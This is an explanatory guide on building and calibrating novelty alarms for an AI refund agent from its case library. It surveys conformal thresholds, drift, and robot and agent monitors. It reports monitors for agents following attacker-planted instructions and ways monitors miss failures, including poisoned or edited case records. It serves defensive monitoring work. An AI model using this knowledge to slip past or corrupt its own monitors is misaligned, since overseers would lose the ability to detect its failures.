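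For example, the web research agent Memento (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a record to its case bank after each task. The record contains the task, the plan and a label for success or failure. When the agent gets a new task, it retrieves past records and gives them to the language model that does the planning. The model never changes, so everything the agent learns is stored in the case bank.

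To test this on unfamiliar tasks, Zhou and colleagues filled the case bank using four collections of factual questions, then tried three other collections with different question styles. Retrieving the four most relevant cases for each question improved scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points, so past cases can help with questions from outside the collections that produced them. This makes distance a less reliable alarm, because a distant case may still be useful. However, an agent can answer the questions in all seven collections by searching the web, so the new ones were still broadly the same kind of task. Memento also always retrieves a fixed number of cases, however distant, so it never treats a lack of precedent as a warning.

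A few past cases gave most of the benefit. Across seven collections, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 59.9 with no past cases to 63.6 with one and 64.5 with four, but was 63.9 with 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small, carefully chosen memory works best.

The benefit of accumulating cases over time is less clear. In another test, the agent's accuracy rose from 79.8 to 84.9 percent over five rounds. But the version without a case memory rose slightly more, from 78.7 to 84.5 percent, so the case memory's lead shrank to 0.4 points. A variant that learned to predict which past cases would lead to success, instead of retrieving the most similar ones, reached 85.4 percent. This is a modern version of Smyth and Keane's idea of retrieving useful cases, though its gain over retrieving by similarity was small here.

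Zhou and colleagues store failures so the agent can avoid repeating them, but they did not test whether it still repeats some. Their labels also came from questions with known answers, which a shop does not have for its own cases.

Suppose the concert is canceled before the alarm is running, and the agent pays a customer whom the promoter has already repaid. People seldom complain about being paid twice, so the shop records the payment as undisputed and the mistake goes into the library as a success. The next ticket holder's request might then lie 0.03 from its nearest past case instead of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.15, an alarm based on the nearest case would no longer sound for this mistake. An alarm based on the tenth-nearest case would keep sounding until the library held ten double payments. By then every close neighbor would also support paying, so the agreement measures would indicate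 high confidence.

A library that includes every action makes repeated errors look familiar, because the distance shows that the agent has been in a similar situation before but doesn't show whether it did the right thing. Retries cause a milder form of the problem. If an agent attempts one task ten times and saves each attempt, that single episode can supply all ten nearest neighbors. The shop should count those attempts as one case.

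### Deciding what to keep

The simplest protection is to keep any request that set off the alarm out of the library until a person has confirmed the decision. Other requests need some checking too, because their recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Random checks are good at finding common errors but poor at finding new ones. If double payments make up 1 percent of requests, a random check of 50 requests has only about a 40 percent chance of including one. Checking the first few requests of each new kind would find new errors much sooner.

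If the library stores only confirmed successes, the alarm keeps sounding for any kind of situation the agent repeatedly gets wrong, because no case of that kind enters the library and the distance to stored cases stays large. The disadvantage is that the library leaves out failures, which are often the most informative cases and could serve as warnings.

Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, keeps the two apart. Stocker's agent enters data science competitions, and a run must pass four tests to join its library:

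- The code ran without an error.
- It produced a measurable score.
- That score beat the best so far.
- The run was not a near-duplicate of a stored case, unless it did better than that case.

Runs that fail either of the first two tests go into a separate index, which the agent searches for warnings about failed approaches. In a small trial with four runs per competition, the memory raised accuracy in one competition from 0.810 to 0.815. In the other, the agent without the memory improved more. This is too little evidence to show that the memory helps, but keeping the failed runs separate is sensible.

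An alarm should not copy the requirement to beat the best score so far, because correct but unremarkable refunds help it recognize ordinary requests. With a separate index of failures, the shop could sound the alarm when a request is far from every confirmed success *or* close to a known failure. The failure check would catch the second double payment for a concert. Unless the shop measures distance to failures on the payout fields alone, the check would work badly for diverted refunds, because hundreds of honest shoe returns are just as close to the one that went wrong.

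Another option is to turn failures into written rules. In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) have an agent review its log after each task, convert errors into instructions such as rechecking a data format, and turn repeated successes into reusable procedures. On each of six kinds of complex task, this matched or beat the best of four simpler methods. A rule about checking with the promoter would apply to every canceled concert, whatever its precedent distance. But the alarm still needs the original cases, because it can't measure precedent distance from rules alone.

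Using a formula to score new cases can add mistakes to the library. Hatalis and colleagues propose keeping a case if a weighted sum of its qualities, including novelty and effectiveness, reaches a threshold. With equal weights on those two and no other qualities, a decision scoring 0.9 for novelty and 0.2 for effectiveness would average 0.55 and pass a threshold of 0.5, so a mistake could enter the library because it was unfamiliar. It is safer to require a confirmed outcome first and consider novelty afterward.

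**Mislabeled and duplicate cases.** Delany and Cunningham (2004), in *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System*, edited their filter's library in two stages to remove noise and redundancy. Noise should be removed first. If someone wrongly recorded a shoe return as refused, its outcome would differ from those of all its neighbors, so no other case could "solve" it. The competence model would then class it as pivotal and keep it, while deleting the correct cases around it as redundant.

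**Dates and stale cases.** Every case needs a date, and preferably a note of the policy then in force. Deleting every case older than two years might remove the only piano return and make the next one look novel. Wilson describes a method, due to Salganicoff, that deactivates an old case only once a similar newer one is available. It would retire old shoe returns but keep the piano return. This method isn't enough when the rules change suddenly, because the shop has to withdraw the outdated cases at once. If the return period has been shortened to 30 days, those are the refunds it paid after day 30. A request on day 45 may then have no similar valid precedent, and the alarm can sound until staff have confirmed a few decisions under the new rule.

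For predictable changes, Wilson instead suggests leaving the old cases alone and correcting their solutions after retrieval. If a system always underestimates building costs, one rule can raise all its estimates without changing the record of past prices. But the correction affects only the decision. A distance alarm would still treat the old cases as precedents, so the team also has to decide whether they should count as precedents.

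Anyone who can add or alter records can make a dangerous request look familiar, so the shop should restrict and log changes to the library.

Legitimate upkeep also changes precedent distances. If the effective dimension is 3, removing half the library at random makes the typical precedent distance about 26 percent longer, even though the requests haven't changed. The shop therefore needs to recheck its threshold after any large cleanup.

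## Set the alarm threshold

To use precedent distance as an alarm, the shop has to decide how large a distance is too large. The natural comparison is the usual distance between an ordinary request and its nearest past case, which the shop can calculate from its existing library.

### Scoring past cases against the rest of the library

1. Take one past case out of the library.
2. Measure its distance to the nearest of the remaining 9,999.
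3. Put it back, and repeat for every other case.
4. Sort the 10,000 distances and pick the one that 95 percent of them do not exceed.

Without step 1, each case's nearest match would be itself, at a distance of zero. If the 9,500th smallest distance is 0.15, the threshold is 0.15, and about 5 percent of ordinary requests should set off the alarm. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold of its robot monitor, AESOP, this way.

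The shop should also leave out other messages about the same order, as it does when estimating the effective dimension. Otherwise near-copies will make the threshold too low, and new requests, which have no near-copy yet, will set off the alarm far more than 5 percent of the time.

Even then, 5 percent is only an estimate, because the same cases serve as both the library and the test of it. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which sets thresholds for teams of language-model agents, reuses its training runs in a similar way and calls its 5 percent level nominal for that reason. For a guarantee, the shop can keep 8,000 cases as the library and score the other 2,000 only to set the threshold. It can add those 2,000 to the library afterward. Extra cases never lengthen a precedent distance, so ordinary requests won't set off more alarms, though the threshold will be slightly looser than necessary.

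### The conformal version

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a threshold into a guarantee. For a new request with score $s$ and $n$ calibration cases with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, it computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where the symbol # means "the number of." The alarm sounds if $p$ is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5 percent. Like sigma dissimilarity, $p$ expresses how unusual a distance is, but it does not require a bell curve.

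The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose we have 19 calibration cases and the new request is ordinary. If the 20 requests are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information about their scores, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, and the highest score gives $p=1/20$. More generally, the chance that an ordinary request gets a $p$ of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any score, including one from a poor embedding.

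With 19 calibration cases, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/20, so 5 percent is the strictest usable level. An alarm set to 1 percent would never sound. A 1 percent level requires at least 99 cases, and a 0.1 percent level requires at least 999.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used exactly 19 successful runs for each of four robot tasks, such as picking up a needle. Their score measures how badly the latest camera images fit a model trained on successful demonstrations, rather than the distance to a precedent, but the calibration works the same way. They set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of the 19 runs. On 80 new successful runs, the alarm for the robot's wrist camera sounded twice.

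A second alarm used a fixed camera and had the same 5 percent guarantee. It caught 46.2 percent of 320 failed runs, while the wrist-camera alarm caught 95.6 percent. When the robot gripped the needle insecurely, the wrist-camera alarm caught 18 of 20 failures and the fixed-camera alarm caught none.

The guarantee only limits false alarms on situations like the calibration data. The calculation uses only ordinary situations, so it gives no information about how novel ones will score. An alarm that never sounded would satisfy the guarantee, as would one that sounded at random in one run out of 20.

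### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that users with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 19 runs, there is a 38 percent chance ($0.95^{19}$) that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5 percent, which happens whenever all 19 scores fall below the level that 95 percent of ordinary runs stay under. The chance that it exceeds 10 percent is 14 percent. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) argues that an average over a hypothetical population is therefore the wrong target for a single continuing deployment.

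More cases reduce this risk. With 59 independent cases and the threshold set at their maximum, the chance of a true rate above 5 percent is $0.95^{59}$, just under 5 percent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) treats 59 as the minimum for a 5 percent alarm. For one set of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent cases and set no threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on step-by-step math solutions and found that the stricter one, which provides the extra confidence, caught fewer wrong answers.

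Bad calibration data usually causes missed detections rather than false alarms. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unnoticed outliers tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold and push the false alarm rate below the intended level. With only 19 runs, a single failed run mislabeled as a success could set the threshold.

### Repeated checks during one run

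The refund alarm has so far run once per request, but an agent may take 50 steps to settle a complicated one, and the shop may want to check each step. If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

Steps in the same run usually resemble each other, so the real figure will probably be lower. If the steps aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

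Calibrating on whole runs fixes this. The shop records the highest score in each ordinary run, uses these maxima as the calibration scores, and compares each step's score in a new run with the resulting threshold. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only complete runs have to be exchangeable. Huang and colleagues did this with their 19 surgical runs. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, derives two thresholds from run maxima, one for holding an action and a stricter one for blocking it.

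However, a higher threshold also misses more novel steps. The table is based on the assumptions that ordinary step scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that novel steps score 3 standard deviations higher on average.

| Steps per run | Chance of a false alarm in the run at 5 percent per step | Threshold that limits this to 5 percent (standard deviations) | Chance of catching a single novel step at that threshold |
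|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 1.6 | 91 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 2.3 | 75 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 2.6 | 67 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent | 2.8 | 58 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent | 3.1 | 47 percent |

The loss is worst for brief events, such as a refund, which takes only one step to pay. If the novel situation lasts five steps instead, a 50-step alarm has about a 96 percent chance of catching it.

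Real monitors can lose much more than this. One of Gao's monitors, which read a language model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting when an agent would follow instructions planted by an attacker. When Gao set a 5 percent threshold using the highest score among ten attempts at each task, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, set the threshold using the highest score from each healthy run and tested the monitor on an outside collection of agent runs. The AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5 percent level the monitor caught only 4.8 percent of the failures, no better than random alarms. Most of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong, and Dubey's score needs several steps to build up.

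Some monitors do much better. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on past failures as well as successes. It caught between 56 and 93 percent of failures on four agent benchmarks, with thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms.

Run length also affects the false alarm rate. If most calibration runs took ten steps, a 50-step run has more chances to cross the threshold and is more likely to raise a false alarm. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) vary the threshold over the course of a robot run. They use a band that the designer can set so that, for example, 95 percent of successful runs should stay inside it from start to finish. A band like this isn't clearly better than a constant threshold. In the surgical tests, it caught fewer failures with the wrist camera (87.5 percent) and slightly more with the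 fixed camera (50.6 percent).

Another option is to accumulate evidence over the run instead of reacting to the single worst step. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts each run with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every step. Suppose an ordinary step raises a flag at most 5 percent of the time, whatever came before. The score could then be multiplied by 10 after a flag and by 0.53 after a step without one. On average, an ordinary step would not raise the score, and by Ville's inequality the score would have at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20 in a run of ordinary steps. With the alarm set at 20, two flags in a row at the start stop the run. After ten steps without a flag, however, it takes five in a row, so this version is slow to detect trouble that starts late. In a test on coding tasks, the paper's method cut the tokens used (the units of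 text a model reads and writes) by 34 percent, but it also stopped 13.6 percent of the runs that did not need stopping.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one step in 1,000 is novel, and the alarm has a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are novel and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary steps. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9 percent, are for novel steps.

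With $\pi$ for the share of steps that are novel, the general formula is

$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Catching more novel steps would hardly help. Even if the alarm caught every one, only 2.0 percent of alarms would be correct. To make half of them correct, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1 percent without losing any detections, and setting a conformal threshold that strict requires more than 1,000 calibration cases.

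The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits the share of *ordinary* steps that set off the alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The share of real alarms was much higher in the earlier batch of 1,000 refund requests (40 out of 135), mainly because one request in 20 was novel.

Counting by run also improves the figures. If novel steps occur independently, about 4.9 percent of 50-step runs contain at least one. With a 5 percent false positive rate per run and the reduced sensitivity in the last row of the table, about a third of alarms would then be real. But if the novel steps all come from a few very strange runs, fewer runs contain one and the share of real alarms drops again. Whether the shop can tolerate this many false alarms depends on how much each stop costs.

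### Sparse regions of the library

A single threshold can meet its overall target while failing for particular kinds of request. Suppose 9,500 of the shop's past cases are for shoes and other common items, with precedent distances below 0.20. The other 500 are for furniture, which varies more, and their distances are all above 0.20. A threshold at the 95th percentile falls at about 0.20. The false alarm rate is 5 percent, as intended, but the alarm sounds for every furniture return and none of the common items, so staff will soon learn to ignore it. A novel request that lies 0.15 from a shoe return would not trigger the alarm, even though ordinary shoe returns might be only 0.05 apart.

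The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of request. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) similarly sets separate limits for different kinds of fields in an agent's software commands, to limit the harmful changes that get through. Fields that say where an action is directed, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12 percent of the total, so a 1 percent limit on harm averaged over all fields could allow harm in about 8 percent of these fields. Separate limits prevent this but need enough data for each kind. Passwords and other credentials were so rare in the study's data that the strictest limit it could certify for them averaged between 6.7 and 63.6 percent, depending on the model, so the study pooled the rare kinds. The shop's 500 furniture returns are plenty for a separate threshold, but its four piano returns could not support a level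 stricter than 20 percent.

Local scaling, the comparison with neighbors' own distances that also helps against hubs, avoids the need to define kinds at all. A standard version in anomaly detection, the local outlier factor, starts from an adjusted distance between a request $x$ and a past case $q$,

$$\text{reach}(x,q)=\max\{\,r_k(q),\ \lVert x-q\rVert\,\},$$

where $r_k(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to its own $k$-th nearest case. Taking the larger of the two stops tiny differences between close cases from affecting the result. If $\bar r(x)$ is the average of this distance over the $k$ nearest cases, then

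$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q}\frac{\bar r(x)}{\bar r(q)}.$$

A value near 1 means the request is about as isolated as its neighbors. The novel request near the shoe returns scores 3. A furniture return at a distance of 0.33, among cases 0.30 apart, scores only 1.1. The global threshold ranked these two in the opposite order. The factor has no natural cutoff, so the shop should compute it for the calibration cases and apply the conformal formula to the results.

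Local scaling can raise false alarms when past cases are tightly clustered. If hundreds of nearly identical returns from one faulty batch of boots lie 0.001 apart, an ordinary boot return 0.02 away from them scores 20. Removing near-duplicates or choosing a larger $k$ helps prevent this. Local scaling can also miss novel cases, which is harder to fix. If the first concert ticket request lies 0.40 from a few unusual past cases that are themselves 0.35 apart, it scores only 1.1 and raises no alarm. The shop could run the global and local alarms together, each with a 2.5 percent false alarm rate, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5 percent.

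### Drift and recalibration

All these guarantees require new ordinary situations to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Some tests on data from the same source go well. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, met its risk target on held-out data. When conditions change, the error rate can be well above its target. Gao set thresholds for a 10 percent false alarm rate and got 18.7 to 20 percent on new tasks. If nothing had changed, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2 percent.

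A new model can cause a much larger shift. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one language model and then used it on agents running another, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating on the new model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The refund alarm is less exposed to this problem if it scores only the customer's request, which doesn't depend on the model. If it also scores the agent's own steps, it needs recalibrating after every model update.

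Xu and colleagues saw a similar jump when their robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or clean up a spill with a towel of a new color. Thresholds set under normal conditions flagged most runs, including many that succeeded. Flagging a successful run is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect failure, but not if it is meant to detect novelty. They recalibrated on successful runs from each new setting, which is possible only after that setting has appeared. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which describes a similar monitor for robots, notes that unseen tasks are unavailable at calibration time.

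For gradual change, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. They use conformal risk control, a relative of the method above that limits how often the system accepts a run that in fact failed. It needs past failures as well as successes, and it covers only failures like those. Each calibration run $i$ gets a weight that falls with its distance $d_i$ from the current run,

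$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/h}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/h}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of runs behind the threshold. If one of 100 runs has half the weight and the rest share the other half equally, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 4. The method then subtracts a safety margin from the risk target, and the margin grows as $n_{\text{eff}}$ shrinks. With a target of 8 percent, 100 candidate thresholds and 95 percent confidence, the margin uses up the whole target unless $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 600.

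However, an unfamiliar run can also have a high $n_{\text{eff}}$. If a run is equally far from every calibration run, they all get equal weight, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is as high as possible. Opoku and Banahene therefore also report how far the current runs have drifted from the weighted calibration runs.

In the first simulation, document retrieval and software tools became less reliable partway through. A threshold based only on the final answer then accepted failed runs 10.4 percent of the time. Scoring the whole run cut this to 1.3 percent, and adding the weights and the drift correction cut it to 0.6 percent, so most of the benefit came from scoring whole runs. The full method also intervened in 68 percent of runs. In a harsher test, it intervened in 85 percent and accepted failures only 0.3 percent of the time after the change, but the estimated allowance for drift was typically 67.5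 percentage points. An allowance that large is useless as a limit on risk, though operators can take it as a sign that the calibration data no longer fit.

The shop can watch for drift with less work by tracking how often the alarm sounds for requests that staff later confirm are ordinary. It should be careful about combining many conformal $p$ values into one test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that they all depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set pushes them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way to combine $p$ values, has a false alarm rate of 20.5 percent instead of the intended 5 percent when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases. They also give a correction.

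The shop should recompute the threshold if the rate has moved, or if it has changed the embedding or cleaned up the library. It should use recent requests that staff have confirmed as ordinary. Using all recent requests would be easier but risky. If the shop recalibrated in the week after the canceled concert, the double payments would count as ordinary and raise the threshold toward 0.40, high enough that the next double payment wouldn't trigger the alarm.

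## Test whether the alarm detects novel situations

Calibration determines how often the alarm sounds for ordinary requests, but the shop needs to test it on novel ones to learn how often it detects them. Most published tests involve robots and vehicles, because researchers can easily put something unfamiliar in front of a camera.

### AESOP's library of normal experience

AESOP, the robot monitor by Sinha and colleagues, is the clearest early test because it works almost exactly like the refund alarm. Software describes in words what the robot sees, and a language model embeds the description. A cache holds the embeddings of observations made while the robot was working normally. The simplest score uses only the cached observation most similar to the current one, and it equals the refund alarm's precedent distance minus 1. The main results use the five most similar observations.

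Each description includes what the robot is, what it is doing and which objects it can see. Embedding an object's name alone did not work in early trials, because whether an object is unusual depends on the task and the object's surroundings. For example, a drone may be ordinary on the ground but not on the landing pad.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the alarm on made-up text observations instead of camera images. They used three robots: a warehouse robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt (1,551 observations), a self-driving taxi (840) and an air taxi (18,400). The warehouse anomalies were obvious, such as a smoking battery among the packages. Some of the air taxi anomalies were subtle, such as a swarming flock of birds, where a flying bird counted as ordinary.

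With 80 percent of the ordinary air-taxi scenarios in the cache, embeddings from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the right answer for 94 percent of scenarios. MPNet, which is about one sixty-fourth the size, reached 93 percent. GPT-4 scored 75 percent when it answered immediately and 86 percent when it reasoned in writing first.

That comparison was unfair to GPT-4, which was given none of the past scenarios and had to guess what the air taxi had encountered before. The stated reason was that the scenarios would not fit in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Current models have much larger context windows.

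Accuracy rose linearly with the share of ordinary concepts in the cache, such as "helipad" or "blimp," but only logarithmically with the number of cases. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 cases to 200 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. This agrees with the shop's competence score, which rose more with one concert ticket refund than with 1,000 extra shoe returns.

However, every ordinary scenario came from a fixed list of concepts, and the 80 percent in the cache covered nearly all of them. The 94 percent was therefore measured with a library that had almost no ordinary gaps, whereas a real shop keeps getting legitimate requests of kinds its library lacks.

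### Stop signs on billboards

The next test used a driving simulator, with anomalies based on real failures of self-driving cars. In one, the car approaches a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. In another, it follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The table gives the results, with thresholds for the nearest-case detectors set at the 95th percentile of ordinary scenes.

| Detector | Input | Anomalous scenes flagged | Ordinary scenes flagged |
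|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest cases, Mistral embeddings | Corrected text | 95% | 5% |
| Five nearest cases, MPNet embeddings | Corrected text | 69% | 5% |
| Five nearest cases, CLIP embeddings | Camera images | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | Text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | Camera images | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the car's own object detector | Camera images | 40% | 13% |

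(CLIP is a model that embeds images, and GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that can read them.)

The first two rows are labeled "corrected" because Sinha and colleagues edited the descriptions, removing false detections and adding missed objects. An object detector had written the descriptions, and it often called a real stop sign "an image of a stop sign," which is how it should have described the billboard. Mistral's accuracy was 94 percent with the corrections and at most 70 percent without them. The result shows that an embedding can pick out an anomaly when the description names it correctly, but producing that description was harder.

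The corrections also make GPT-4 look worse by comparison. The paper describes them only for the embedding models, so GPT-4 probably worked from the raw descriptions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on anomalous and on ordinary scenes, was 78 percent, higher than Mistral's on raw descriptions.

MPNet nearly matched Mistral on the made-up scenarios, which mentioned at most three objects. In the simulator, MPNet's accuracy fell as scenes contained more objects, while Mistral's stayed about the same. One odd object in a crowded scene may be hard to detect, like one changed feature among 300. A model that does well on short examples may fail on longer ones, so a shop should test its embedding on full records, including long messages and orders with many items.

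In the table, the cache included ordinary drives along the same streets where the anomalies later appeared. When the researchers removed those drives, CLIP flagged 57 percent of ordinary scenes instead of 5 percent, apparently because the streets looked new. Among the text-based detectors, Mistral's false positive rate also rose, from 5 to 19 percent, and MPNet's balanced accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent, although the researchers say that the text-based detectors avoided this problem.

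These alarms are false only if the monitor is meant to detect danger, since the streets really were new to the library. The same is true of the alarm for the robot that encountered an unfamiliar spatula. The shop could have this problem too if it opened a branch in another country, because every request might contain an unfamiliar address format and set off the alarm.

### The second stage

AESOP passes each flagged case to a slower language model, which uses the description to decide whether the robot should continue or switch to a safe fallback, such as landing in a field.

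GPT-4 with written reasoning called for a safe way out in 89 percent of the air taxi's dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of its harmless ones. Without written reasoning, those rates were 65 and 6 percent. The rates for Llama 2, a much smaller model, were 52 and 46 percent, which is close to guessing. GPT-4 made no mistakes in the warehouse, where the dangers were more obvious.

A second stage can only reduce the number of detections. If the distance alarm catches 95 percent of dangerous anomalies and the language model recognizes 89 percent of those, the two together catch about 85 percent. In return, the language model dismisses nine in ten of the harmless anomalies.

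The language model is also slow. MPNet took about 0.03 seconds to produce an embedding on the drone's computer, while GPT-4 with written reasoning took 19 seconds over the internet. AESOP's planner therefore keeps several landing sites within reach while the drone waits for an answer. In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, the drone always reached the site the language model chose. With a planner that ignored the delay, it did so in 23 percent of flights.

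Sinha and colleagues also tested the system on a real drone. A computer keyboard on the floor, which the drone had never seen, set off the distance alarm. The drone slowed down, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

### Later tests on a crane, on roads and at a door

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) later got much worse results when they adapted AESOP for comparison in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. They recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane: 80 normal runs, 40 in which something struck the load or its cable, and 120 in which one of the three motors ran at 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of its normal speed. They scored each detector by its average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over looser and looser thresholds. An alarm counted as correct only if it sounded while something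 was wrong.

| Detector | Good sensing | Noisy cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Random signal | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Distance on raw measurements | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| AESOP-style distance on text embeddings | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The AESOP-style detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from the current embedding to a summary of ten normal runs. It did not retrieve individual past cases, so its low score is weak evidence about nearest-case retrieval. But AWARE and the detector that used raw measurements measured the same kind of distance to the same kind of reference, and the three differed mainly in the features they used.

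The text version described the crane in phrases such as "slewing left slowly," with five words for all speeds. A motor at 75 percent of its normal speed could easily get the same word as a healthy one. AWARE instead predicts the crane's next movement, estimates its motors' strength, and measures how far the prediction errors and strength estimates are from normal. Beddow and colleagues also blame the small language model (MPNet again) and the loss of detail when text replaces images.

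Even good features can fail when the change is large. AWARE's estimate of motor strength detected fewer completely stopped motors than motors running at 25 percent strength. The estimator was trained only on strengths between 50 and 150 percent, so its estimates became unreliable for the most severe faults. The prediction errors made up for this because they grew as the motor got weaker. An alarm based on a learned embedding has the same weakness, since nobody knows where the embedding will place an input unlike its training data.

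*AUTOAGENTO* (2026) adapted AESOP to 80 pairs of simulated driving routes. The two routes in a pair have the same start, goal and layout, but one contains an unusual event, such as animals crossing the road. The AESOP version compared a text description of the scene with a cache of normal scenes. If the description was too far from the cached scenes, a language model chose between driving on and stopping.

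The driving model alone completed 75 percent of the familiar routes and 52.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Adding the AESOP version lowered those rates to 52.5 and 45 percent. The drop was three times as large on the familiar routes, where a good novelty alarm should rarely sound. This fits the paper's suggestion that frequent interventions kept the car from making progress.

However, success rates are a poor measure of detection. When the researchers kept the same alarm but gave the car more maneuvers, such as steering around an obstacle, it completed 62.5 percent of familiar routes and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. The 15-point improvement on unfamiliar routes came entirely from a better response. (The paper's own system, which checks each planned path against written rules and has no library of past cases, completed 82.5 and 85 percent.) The pairs would make a good test of novelty detection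 if someone compared how often the alarm sounds on the familiar and unfamiliar routes.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested true nearest-case retrieval on a robot arm reaching for a door handle. Their library held 3,700 images from the camera on its wrist, and an image was anomalous if its nearest neighbor was too far away. Out of 467 new images, 96 showed something wrong, such as a hand in front of the handle. The alarm caught 79 of the 96 and also sounded for about 28 of the 371 normal images, so 74 percent of its alarms were correct. (If only one image in 1,000 had been anomalous, about 1 percent would have been.)

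Many of the false alarms came from images blurred by the robot's own movement. The misses included a collision with the handle, which looked normal to the wrist camera. In a second task, placing an object in a bowl, the alarm usually missed a person shaking the bowl.

The detection rate is probably somewhat inflated, because Santhanam and colleagues chose the threshold using 692 labeled images that showed the same kinds of anomaly as the test. They point out that normal images alone would have been enough to set the threshold. The alarm was still useful. In 20 attempts with deliberate disturbances, the arm reached the handle 15 times with the alarm and its recovery routine, and never without them.

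### Web, coding and customer-service agents

A brief search found no published test of whether distance from the nearest past case detects novelty for agents that browse the web, write code or serve customers. The evidence for the refund alarm therefore comes from robots, vehicles and image classifiers, plus a few studies of agents on related questions.

*TrajAD* (2026) has the design closest to this test. It trained a model to find errors in agents' runs on math, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on tasks in physical environments, a domain absent from its training data. The trained model did better than an untrained one. But because it was trained to look for errors, the result doesn't show how well a distance-based alarm would work or whether the model detected that the domain was new. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does compare an agent's run with stored ones, but uses the comparison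 to predict whether the run will pass or fail.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small network that detects anomalies in the plans of language-model agents. On artificial test sets, it had an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.94. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95, but they took 556 to 734 milliseconds per check, compared with 32 for the network. That delay would hardly matter for an agent handling a refund.

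For customers' messages, the most relevant evidence may be *TAD-Bench* (2025), which applied standard anomaly detectors to text embeddings. The detectors found spam easily because its wording is distinctive. For hate speech and offensive language, the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6. Those messages often use ordinary words and differ from others in tone or intent. The shop can expect similar trouble with a request that has a new purpose but uses familiar words.

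### Building a fair test

The shop can create most of its test cases from its own records.

| Test cases | How the shop gets them | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Keeps recent ones out of the library and the threshold calculation | The alarm rarely sounds |
| New kinds of request | Removes every past case of one kind, such as furniture, from the library | The alarm sounds |
| Subtle novelty | Changes one important detail of a real request | The alarm sounds for the changed version only |
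| Harmless novelty | Collects requests in a new language or from a new country | The alarm sounds, and staff count the cost |
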